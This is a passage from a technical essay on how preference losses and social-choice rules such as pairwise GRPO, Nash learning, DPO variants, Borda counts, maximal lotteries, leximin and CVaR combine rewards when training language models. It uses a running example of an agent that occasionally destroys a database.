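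The experiments used a small artificial task with nine possible choices, four outcomes and 6,000 rounds, in which the adversary could reverse 20 answers. Across four kinds of attack, the average shortfall was between 2,603 and 2,700 with the weights, and between 5,367 and 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but treated all comparisons equally. A version that did not allow for corruption sometimes had a smaller shortfall than either, but with 80 reversed answers its range of plausible rewards excluded the true one in every trial.

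Nobody has shown that this works for language models, whose rewards are not simple sums of known features. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on the number of false answers in advance. A new kind of disaster is likely to have unfamiliar features, so the weighting would give less weight to the first reports of it until similar cases accumulated.

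## Pairwise comparisons and preference losses over groups

The simplest way to stop one extreme reward from distorting an update is to ignore the size of rewards and record only which of two responses scored higher. GRPO does this when its groups contain two responses. Most training on human preferences does something similar, because people who compare two responses usually choose one without saying how much better it is.

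### Groups of two

When a group has two responses, the mean of their rewards lies halfway between them, and the standard deviation is half the gap. GRPO therefore gives the better response an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap is, and gives both 0 if they tie. On average, a response's advantage is the chance that it beats another response from the same policy, minus the chance that it loses. Vojnovic and Yun show that training on groups of two raises the policy's win rate against its own current version.

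In the database example, the win rates are:

| Way of answering | Against Careful | Against Direct | Against Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | – | 10% | 90% |
| Direct | 90% | – | 81% |
| Long shot | 10% | 19% | – |

Direct beats Careful in 90% of comparisons. It loses one comparison per disaster, whether the disaster earns −4 or −4,000. The win rate therefore favors Direct even when the disasters are bad enough to give Careful the higher mean reward.

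If the policy again uses each way of answering a third of the time, then with groups of two, a response that destroys data gets an average advantage of −0.97, and one that does nothing gets −0.63. Destroying data is therefore penalized about 1.5 times as heavily as doing nothing, compared with 11 times under the mean.

A KL penalty does little to change this. Suppose that Direct and Careful are the only options, and let $m$ be the share of comparisons Direct wins minus the share it loses, which comes to 0.8. GRPO then stops at a policy that gives Direct a probability of at least $1-\lambda/m$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. With $\lambda=0.04$, that is at least 95%, even if the reference model almost never answered directly.

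With pass-or-fail rewards, however, comparisons lose no information. If the other response in the pair fails, a pass gets 1 and a fail gets 0; if it passes, a pass gets 0 and a fail gets −1. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the prompt weight is 1 at every success probability, as it is under the mean. Shrinking the group to two removes GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that another paper, *It Takes Two*, found that groups of two matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. It attributes this to GRPO working mainly by contrasting good responses with bad ones, which doesn't require an accurate group average. But reducing the group size also changed the prompt weight, so the result may partly mean that GRPO's usual weights bring little benefit on these benchmarks.

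Small groups do have drawbacks. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training objective fluctuated more with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. At a success probability of 5%, about 90% of pairs produce no update, compared with 44% of groups of 16. However, sampling eight pairs takes about as much compute as sampling one group of 16, and the chance of getting both a pass and a fail in at least one of the eight pairs is 55%, compared with 56% for the group of 16.

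### Nash learning from human feedback

A policy's win rate depends on which policy it is compared with, whereas the mean, the median and the other rules described so far score a policy on its own. Every policy wins exactly half of its comparisons against itself. Training raises the win rate against the current policy, which itself changes as training proceeds.

Nash learning from human feedback treats this as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response, adjusted by a KL penalty. The goal is an equilibrium. Without the penalty, an equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Vojnovic and Yun point out that GRPO with groups of two has the same payoff, up to constants, although its penalty behaves differently. In the database example, Direct beats both alternatives, so the equilibrium without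 a penalty is to answer with Direct every time.

Nash learning requires only the probability that people prefer one response to another, not rewards. These probabilities can form cycles that no set of scores could reproduce.

### LamPO: pairs within larger groups

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LamPO*, apply pairwise comparisons to groups of eight. They argue that GRPO loses information about how responses compare with each other when it reduces the group to a mean and a standard deviation. Their advantage for response $i$ adds up its reward gaps with all the others:

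$$A_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i-r_j)\;s\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\ell_j}{\tau}\right),\qquad s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the log-probability of the whole response under the policy that sampled it, and the temperature $\tau$ is 1.5. Unlike a comparison within a group of two, this formula keeps the size of each reward gap, so a response with a reward of −4,000 has a very large effect unless the code normalises the advantages afterwards.

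Comparing responses in pairs does not by itself keep any information that GRPO discards, so any difference must come from the weights. If every weight is one half, the sum is half of the leave-one-out advantage. Bay and Yearick note that this advantage is the same as subtracting the group mean, apart from a factor of $G/(G-1)$.

Those weights are larger for responses that are already likely under the policy. Suppose two long solutions have log-probabilities of −300 and −330. The weight is then almost 1 for the likelier solution and almost 0 for the other. Training raises the likelier solution's probability if it is the better of the two and lowers it otherwise, but in both cases this pair gives the less likely solution almost no advantage of its own. A rare correct solution, which max@k would strongly reinforce, can therefore get very little credit.

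LamPO averaged higher than GRPO across four reasoning benchmarks on all three models tested, by 2.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.7 for Qwen3-4B and 1.5 for Phi-4-mini. But LamPO also adds a reward for overlap with the wording of a reference solution. Without that reward, LamPO scored 89.2% on MATH-500 with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 89.3% for GRPO. It still led by 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which is about one problem out of 30. These results are weak evidence that the pairwise weights help. Yuan and colleagues warn that pairwise gaps may amplify errors when the reward is noisy.

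### Preference models and the Borda count

Reward models fitted to people's comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is $s(u(a)-u(b))$, where $s$ is the logistic function and $u$ is the score the reward model learns. This treats people as noisy judges of one shared scale. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out how the fitted scores combine people's preferences when they want different things.

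Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss is zero, which gives for every response $a$

$$\sum_{b}s\big(u(a)-u(b)\big)=\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

The right side is the average number of comparisons that $a$ wins against all the other responses. Dividing this by the number of responses gives $a$'s *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. The left side rises with $u(a)$, so whichever of two responses has the higher Borda count always gets the higher score. The result assumes unlimited data, a model that can fit any scores, and pairs drawn uniformly from all the responses.

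The Borda count of response $a$ is also its average percentile across people's individual rankings of the responses. Groups of two similarly replace each reward with its rank among the policy's responses. In both cases, very high and very low values lose much of their influence.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and mostly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to the other 80%. Including it has a mean benefit of 1.2 points, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them lower. Every comparison would have the same result if the information were worth 1,000 points to the users who need it.

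No algorithm can therefore recover the mean benefit from comparisons alone, and they prove this in general, even for unlimited data. Under mild conditions, the scores rank responses in the same order as their means if people's disagreements have the same distribution for every response. The distributions differ for Direct and Careful, because Direct has a rare disaster and Careful has no variation. If raters could see what happened to the database, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons between these two would score Direct 2.2 points higher, however bad the disasters were.

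Predicting a distribution of scores for each response can restore some of the lost caution. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without marking which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help). They then trained models to predict a distribution of scores and ranked responses by its 1% quantile. This lowered the rate from 32% to 13% in one version, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness, and from 31% to 20% in another, with a two-point loss. A low quantile helps here because the harmful responses are the ones on which the two kinds of label conflict. The tests covered only the reward models, not policies trained with them.

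### Condorcet winners and maximal lotteries

The Borda count can also reject a response that a majority ranks first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a favourite from three colours. A colour earns one point each time someone prefers it to another colour, so each person's first choice gets two points and their second gets one.

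| Ranking | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people: red, green, blue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Three people: blue, red, green | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The totals add up to 15, as they should for five people with three comparisons each. Red wins the Borda count, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Blue also beats green by three votes to two, so it is the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Red wins only because all five people prefer it to green. Without green, blue would win by three points to two, so adding a colour that nobody ranks first changes the winner from blue to red.

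Whether this is a flaw depends on how strong the preferences are, which the comparisons don't record. Nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. With these same rankings, red is the better compromise if those two hate blue and the other three only slightly prefer it to red, but not if the three care deeply about blue.

A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. Suppose Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. A *maximal lottery* handles such cycles by choosing an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the lottery in expected votes. In this cycle, each colour gets a probability of one third. When a Condorcet winner exists, it gets all the probability.

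Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning leads to a maximal lottery if there is no KL penalty and indifferent people choose at random. They tested this by training Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 artificial comparisons for each population. With the five people above, ordinary RLHF learned to answer red almost every time, while a method from the Nash learning family learned to answer blue. Once green was removed, both answered blue. With the cycle, RLHF settled on green, an arbitrary choice, while the other method gave each colour about a third of the time. (One passage in the paper gives a different population for the first test, in which 60% rank red first. Red would win under either rule there, so the reported results must come from the five-person population.)

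In the database example, Direct wins under all three of these voting rules. It has the highest Borda count, and it is the Condorcet winner, so it also wins the maximal lottery. The rules use only the outcomes of comparisons, so the size of the rare loss has no effect.

### A winner that fails a subgroup

Maximal lotteries also depend on how the votes are pooled. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* that these lotteries can favour a language model that does badly for some of its users. They study how to choose among finished models, but the same rule applies to choosing among responses.

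One of their examples has three models and two groups of users. Among English speakers, Model 1 beats each of the others 80% of the time, and Model 2 beats Model 3 at the same rate. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which Model 1 beats Model 2, Model 2 beats Model 3, and Model 3 beats Model 1, each 80% of the time. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, Model 1 narrowly beats Model 3 overall and is the Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery then gives Model 1 all the probability, although it wins only 20% of its comparisons with Model 3 among Spanish speakers.

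Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which maximises the worst win rate over a range of possible mixtures of groups. If the range covers every mixture, the robust lottery in this example uses Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third. This raises the lowest win rate in either group, against any rival, from 20% to 40%. English speakers are worse off, because Model 1 would now beat the lottery 60% of the time among them.

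They also applied the method to votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version spread its probability over four models, and its win rate was higher in the worst-served group and modestly lower in the best-served ones. It also reduced the gap between win rates on the votes used to compute the lottery and on new votes, from about 6% to 2%.

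This method requires a group label for each comparison, and it protects only the groups that someone thought to label. Because it still counts votes, a small subgroup gets the same protection whether its loss is serious or trivial.

### DPO and its group versions

Many developers train on stored comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, starts from the best policy under standard RLHF, $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\lambda}$. Solving this for the reward gives $r=\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. DPO puts this *implicit reward*, $\hat r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, into the Bradley–Terry model and minimises

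$$-\log s\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a shared multiplier proportional to $s(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$. The multiplier is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and close to zero once it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards and no clipping, GRPO's update is an average over all pairs of one passing and one failing response. Each pair contributes the same difference of gradients as in DPO, but DPO's weights depend on how well the policy already separates the pair, while GRPO's depend only on how many responses in the group passed.

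With several stored responses per prompt, developers can compare sets instead of pairs. Two methods from 2024 do this differently. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, divide the responses into a chosen set $C$ and a rejected set $D$, and minimise

$$-\log P,\qquad P=\frac{\sum_{i\in C}e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{i\in C}e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\in D}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

Differentiating this shows which responses dominate. The update multiplies the gradient of $\hat r_i$ for a chosen response by

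$$(1-P)\,\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{k\in C}e^{\hat r_k}}$$

For a rejected response, the multiplier has the same form but with a minus sign, and the sum runs over $D$. In each set, a soft-max divides the weight according to implicit rewards, so the response whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model gets the largest share, whether or not the grader scored it highest.

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces multi-sample DPO, which averages the implicit rewards in each set of responses and applies the DPO loss to the two averages. Every response in a set therefore gets the same weight. The table shows the multipliers for two chosen and two rejected responses.

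| Response | Implicit reward | Multi-Preference Optimization | Multi-sample DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Chosen | −1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Rejected | 1 | −0.44 | −0.25 |
| Rejected | −1 | −0.06 | −0.25 |

The soft-max seems sensible for rejected responses, since it concentrates on the mistake that the policy has become most likely to make. For chosen responses, it favours the one that already has the highest implicit reward. The loss can get close to zero when a single chosen response has a high implicit reward, even if the others have become less likely than they were before training.

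Gupta and colleagues also propose a weighted version that uses the grader's scores. The main text multiplies each response's term in the sums by $e^{\alpha|d|}$, where $d$ is the difference between its score and the prompt's average and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The appendix uses $e^{\alpha d}$ instead, which gives the same weights for chosen responses but has the opposite effect on rejected ones. Suppose two rejected responses are 0.5 and 3 points below average, with $\alpha=1$ and equal implicit rewards. The worse response gets about 12 times the weight of the other under the main text's formula, and about a twelfth under the appendix's. A developer who wants to suppress the worst responses would need to check which version the code uses.

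The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to 805 requests. On its length-corrected win rate, the basic set loss scored 18.4% for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, compared with 16.6% and 16.9% for DPO. The weighted version reached 20.3% and 20.1%. The gap was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 49.0% against 40.3%, but it is less convincing because the DPO figure comes from an earlier paper. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites the same paper for a DPO score of 48.2% on this model, so most of the gap may reflect differences in the training data.

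Averaging is most useful when the labels are unreliable. Wang and colleagues labelled every response from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as better than every response from an 8-billion-parameter one. This is wrong for some pairs, but the label is more likely to be correct when it compares the averages of several responses from each model. Larger sets generally improved the results with these labels. When GPT-4o labelled the sets instead, comparing sets of several responses had no clear advantage over comparing single responses.

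### Which response to reject

Developers who use DPO often sample several responses, score them with a reward model, and train on the best and the worst. Xiao and colleagues found that taking more samples eventually hurts, even though the best response gets better. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate was 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

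For each prompt, they then found the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards and picked the responses with rewards closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$, along with the highest and lowest. These seven responses form 21 pairs. They trained four models on each kind of pair, using 200 samples per prompt, and pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ usually worked best. The table shows a follow-up with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 samples, in which the chosen response always has the highest reward.

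| Rejected response | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise rejecting a response with a reward near $\mu-2\sigma$, but rejecting an average response worked almost as well. Avoiding the lowest-reward responses seems to matter more than choosing an exact reward level. In practice, they take the best of all the samples as the preferred response and reject the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, although with normally distributed rewards it is only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean on average. Judging by the table, this seems low enough. With this method, results generally improved as they raised the number of samples from five to 200.

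Their explanation is that the gap between the highest and lowest rewards grows with the number of samples, until the logistic function in the loss is nearly flat. But DPO's loss contains the implicit rewards, not the grader's. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so all pairs get the same multiplier, however far apart the grader scored them. Their training curves, in which pairs of the highest and lowest responses reached the lowest loss, suggest a better explanation. The policy easily learned to tell those responses apart, and then had little left to learn from those pairs. The worst of 400 responses may also be so unusual that avoiding it hardly improves a typical answer.

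AlpacaEval measures typical answers, though, and a developer worried about rare disasters may want them in the training data. Suppose a policy always answers with Direct, but disasters are rarer than in the original example, making up less than about 5% of responses. The reward closest to $\mu-2\sigma$ is then 1, so the rejected response is an ordinary success. The older practice of rejecting the lowest-reward response would have picked a disaster whenever the sample contained one.

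## Which principles from social choice select which rule

Voting rules use only people's choices. Welfare economists also consider how much each person gains or loses, and how to judge a change that helps some people and harms others. Developers face a similar problem when they combine rewards in training, and economists have worked out which rules follow from which principles. Their theorems show which principles a developer who prefers the median to the mean has to give up, though the developer still has to decide which principles to accept.

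### Responses as people

Suppose 1,000 users send the database prompt and each receives one sampled response. Let the reward of each response be the welfare of the user who receives it. Careful leaves everyone at 0.4. Direct leaves about 900 users at 1 and 100 at −4, while Long shot leaves about 100 at 3 and 900 at 0. The aggregation rule then acts as a *social welfare function*, which ranks situations using only the list of everyone's welfare.

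Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, survey the main principles for such rankings. Four of them matter here:

- *Anonymity*: swapping two people's welfare levels makes no difference.
- *Pareto*: a change that makes everyone better off is an improvement. The strong version also counts a change that helps someone and hurts nobody.
- *Continuity*: tiny changes in welfare don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
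- *Separability*: people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it.

Separability excludes the median, because the median's ranking of two policies can depend on the reward of someone who gets the same reward under both. Suppose one policy gives Ana 0 and Bob 3, another gives each of them 1, and Carla gets the same reward under both. The second policy has the higher median if Carla's reward is 0 (1 against 0), but the first does if her reward is 3 (3 against 1).

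### The mean and leximin

The other important principles concern how welfare is measured. Suppose everyone's welfare is measured on the same scale, but the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Then multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to it, should not change the ranking.

For three or more people, Blackorby and Bossert combine this condition with anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a very weak equity condition. The equity condition requires only that, in at least one case, narrowing the gap between two people by raising the lower welfare and reducing the higher is no worse than leaving it alone. Only two kinds of ranking meet all these conditions. One ranks by the sum of welfare, except perhaps when sums tie, which for a fixed number of people is the same as ranking by the mean. The other is *leximin*, which compares the worst-off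 people, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on.

Continuity then rules out leximin. Leximin ranks a policy with rewards of 0 and 100 above one with rewards of 0 and 1, but raising the second policy's lower reward from 0 to 0.001 reverses the order.

Leximin also has a more direct derivation, which *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) credits to Peter Hammond. Suppose two people prefer different options, and one of them is worse off than the other under either option. If the worse-off person's preference always prevails, then anonymity and strong Pareto lead to leximin, with no assumption about scales. This requirement is very strong, because a gain of 0.01 for the worse-off user would justify a loss of 1,000 for the other, as long as the other stayed ahead. People often associate this priority for the worst-off with the philosopher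 John Rawls, though he applied it to goods such as basic liberties rather than to welfare.

The mean can also be derived without separability, by assuming that only each person's gains and losses between options matter. Adding a constant to each person's welfare then leaves the ranking unchanged, even if the constant differs between people, as long as it is the same under both options. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, give a short proof based on an argument by John Milnor. The argument can be illustrated with three users who get 4, 1 and 1 under one policy and 2, 2 and 2 under another.

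1. Sort both lists, which anonymity allows. They become (1, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 2).
2. At each position, subtract the smaller number from both lists. This leaves (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0).
3. Sort and subtract again. The lists become (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which are the same once sorted.

The two policies must therefore rank equally. The same steps eventually make any two lists with the same sum identical, and Pareto determines the ranking when the sums differ.

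In 1955, John Harsanyi derived the sum from assumptions about choices under risk. Suppose every person ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does an observer who judges for society. If the observer is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is, the observer's ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Stronger versions of this Pareto condition make the weights positive, and anonymity makes them equal.

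However, "utility" here means the scale that explains a person's choices between gambles. If users prefer Careful's certain 0.4 to Direct's gamble with a mean of 0.5, rewards are not utilities in this sense, and Harsanyi's argument supports averaging a transformed reward. The transformation $-e^{-r}$ gives the soft-min rule with $\beta=-1$.

### Quantiles, sorted averages and exponential means

Now suppose that only the order of rewards is meaningful, so we can say that one user is better off than another but not by how much. The ranking must then stay the same under any relabelling of the scale that preserves the order. If we also require anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity, the only rules left are those that use only the reward of the person at one fixed rank, such as the worst-off, the median or the best-off. Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts established this around 1980. Such a rule is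 a quantile rule, which Blackorby and Bossert call a "strong positional dictatorship".

Weighted averages of sorted rewards need a weaker version of Milnor's assumption. John Weymark's version allows different constants for different people only if the constants leave the order of the people unchanged. In the 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that this condition, with a common change of unit, anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity, leads to a weighted sum of sorted welfare. This family includes max@k, CVaR and the trimmed mean. Ronald Yager proposed the same formula in 1988 for decisions with several criteria and called it *ordered weighted averaging*.

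Many economists would add the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, under which a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their positions. Even a weaker version, under which such a transfer never makes things worse, requires that the weights not increase from the lowest reward to the highest. CVaR and min@k satisfy the weaker version, but max@k, the median and the trimmed mean don't.

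The soft-max and soft-min rules come from keeping separability and giving up the freedom to change the unit. With three or more people, anonymity, separability, continuity and strong Pareto imply that the ranking follows a sum $\sum_i\varphi(r_i)$ for some increasing function $\varphi$. If adding a constant $b$ to every reward must preserve the ranking, then

$$\varphi(r+b)=a(b)\,\varphi(r)+c(b)$$

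for some numbers $a(b)>0$ and $c(b)$. Differentiating with respect to $r$ shows that shifting the reward only multiplies the slope of $\varphi$ by a constant. The slope must then be constant or exponential, so $\varphi$ is linear, which gives the mean, or exponential, which gives the soft-max and soft-min. (Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo had characterised the wider class of averages that transform, average and transform back in 1930.)

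Blackorby and Bossert's version of this theorem lists only the mean and the soft-min rules. This seems to be an oversight, because the soft-max rule satisfies every axiom they use, including anonymity. Excluding it requires an axiom that explicitly favors equality, such as the Pigou–Dalton principle, which d'Aspremont and Gevers include in their version.

### Comparing the rules, and the axioms for financial risk

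The table applies these principles to the rules in earlier sections. The first three columns show whether the ranking of policies stays the same under a change of scale. "Averaging is safe" means that if two gambles have equal scores, a gamble whose reward in every outcome is the average of theirs scores at least as high.

| Rule | Add a constant | Double every reward | Relabel, keeping the order | Separable | Every gain counts | Averaging is safe |
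|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimum | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Median or higher quantile | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Max@k | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Min@k | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Soft-max | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
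| Soft-min | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Product (positive rewards) | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Leximin has the best row in the table, but it isn't continuous and no single number can represent it, so gradient training can't optimize it directly. A soft-min rule with a very negative $\beta$ approximates it.

In 1999, Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed a similar list for finance, with four axioms for a "coherent" measure of risk. Applied to rewards, the axioms require that higher rewards in every outcome never lower the score, that adding a constant to the rewards raises the score by that constant, that doubling the rewards doubles the score, and that the score of two gambles added together is at least the sum of their separate scores. Given the third axiom, the fourth is equivalent to requiring that the average of two gambles score at least as high as the average of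 their scores. The mean, the minimum, min@k and CVaR meet all four axioms. The soft-min rule fails the third, and quantiles generally fail the fourth.

The failure of quantiles matters in practice. Suppose Direct repairs the two halves of a database in separate attempts, each with half the stakes and an independent 10% chance of disaster. The chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 1%, and CVaR for the worst 10% improves from −4 to −1.75. But the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%, so the 15% quantile falls from 1 to −1.5. A developer who used that quantile would reject the split.

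A theorem that d'Aspremont and Gevers take from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler connects the two literatures. If a ranking satisfies weak Pareto and continuity, stays the same under a common change of zero and unit, and favours averaging, then it scores each list by its lowest weighted average over some set of allowed weights. The score is the mean if only equal weights are allowed, and the minimum if all weights are allowed. CVaR lies between the two because it limits how much weight each user can have. With ten users and $\alpha=0.2$, no user may have a weight above one half, so the score is the average for the two worst-off users.

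None of this implies that a policy should mix its ways of answering. Averaging two rewards softens a disaster, whereas choosing at random between two ways of answering only makes it rarer. For rules that weight sorted rewards, let $H(u)$ be the total weight on ranks up to $u$. If all rewards are at most $b$ and at least $a$, the score is

$$T=b-\int_a^b H(F(r))\,dr$$

Mixing two policies averages their distributions $F$. When the weights fall with rank, $H$ is concave, so a mixture scores no more than the average of the two policies' scores. When the weights rise with rank, it scores no less than that average. For example, an even mixture of Careful and Direct has a CVaR of −0.70 for the worst 20%, below the −0.55 average of their separate scores. CVaR therefore favours averaging but not mixing, while max@k favours mixing but not averaging.

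### What reward scales permit

A rule for combining rewards gives meaningful results only if the rewards themselves are meaningful. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between rewards affect the predictions. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to just one prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary.

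The unit of reward has a fixed meaning in a Bradley–Terry model, where a reward gap of 1 always corresponds to a 73% chance that someone prefers the higher-reward response. But this measures how often people agree, not how much they benefit. The unit also affects how far training moves the policy. When the combining rule is the mean, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient $\lambda$.

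Other graders give even less information. A language model that grades answers from 1 to 5 may rank them well even if the step from 3 to 4 is not equal to the step from 1 to 2. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, point out that one can use the median or another fixed rank on such a scale, but not the arithmetic mean. Suppose one policy always earns a 3, and another earns a 4 on 60% of responses and a 1 on the rest. The first policy has the higher mean, 3 against 2.8. If answers graded 4 should count as 6, the second has the higher mean, 4 against 3. The second policy has the higher median in both cases.

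Choosing a rule for combining rewards across prompts raises the same questions, with prompts in place of people. If each prompt has its own arbitrary zero but all prompts share a unit, Milnor's argument applies directly, and the mean is the only rule that treats prompts equally and respects Pareto. This is a good argument for the usual practice of averaging over prompts. When the rewards come from a model fitted to comparisons, it is also an argument against taking the worst responses from a batch of different prompts, as Chaudhary and colleagues do, because which responses count as the worst would depend partly on the arbitrary zeros.

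If the units are arbitrary too, a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Any ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and continuity must follow a single prompt and ignore all the others. Developers can avoid this in two ways.

If each prompt's score has a meaningful zero but its own unit, then continuity, strong Pareto and equal treatment select the product of the scores, which economists call the Nash rule after John Nash's work on bargaining. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so with success probabilities this is the $\log p$ objective of MaxRL. Suppose policy A passes two prompts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and policy B passes them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. A has the higher sum, 1.0 against 0.8, and B has the higher product, 0.15 against 0.09. If the checker accepts only a third of correct answers to the first prompt, the measured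 sums become 0.40 for A and 0.47 for B, which reverses their order, but B still has the higher product. The product is therefore attractive when checkers miss an unknown share of correct answers. With perfect checkers, the probabilities already share a scale, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the product to the mean.

The other way is to impose a common unit. *Relative utilitarianism* rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the available options, then adds them up. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the group standard deviation. This assumes that one standard deviation of reward is worth the same on every prompt. If the responses to one prompt differ by 0.01 because they greet the user differently, and the responses to another differ by 1 because only some of them work, the division treats the two differences as equally important. A Bradley–Terry model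 would predict a nearly even split on the first and a 73% preference on the second, so the division discards information that was in the reward model's scores. Dividing is easier to defend when unrelated graders score different prompts, because their scores have no common unit in the first place.

Arrow objected that under relative utilitarianism, adding an option that everyone considers the worst can change which option comes first. GRPO has a similar weakness, since one terrible response in a group reduces the weight of the differences among the other responses. d'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection is much weaker if there is a fixed worst imaginable outcome. The equivalent for training would be to estimate the spread of rewards for each prompt once, perhaps from the reference model, and keep it fixed as the policy changes.

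### Where responses differ from people

The analogy works best when many users each receive one response, but even then it leaves out something that matters to fairness. d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss Peter Diamond's 1967 example of two identical twins and a fair coin. Each cell gives the first twin's welfare, then the second's.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always favour the first twin | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
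| Let the coin choose the winner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Let the coin decide for both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Many people prefer the second option to the first because both twins have a fair chance, and the third to the second because the twins end up equal. But under every option, half of the welfare levels are 1 and half are 0. An aggregation rule that receives only this distribution must give all three options the same score. It can't distinguish disasters scattered among users from disasters that always hit the same users, or from a fault that hits everyone on the same day.

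Milnor's argument is also hard to apply to responses because it adds a constant to the same person's welfare under both options, and the third response from one policy has no counterpart among the responses from another. The argument works for responses only if there is a particular user behind each one. Separability together with a common scale supports the mean more naturally.

The analogy fails when one user sees $k$ responses and keeps the best. Nobody uses the rejected responses, so making them worse to improve the one the user keeps is not unfair to anyone. Each user should instead count as a person whose welfare is the best of the $k$ rewards. The mean welfare over users is then max@k, so someone who accepts the utilitarian sum can train on max@k without changing principles. The same reasoning leads to min@k when each user runs an agent $k$ times and suffers the consequences of its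 worst run.

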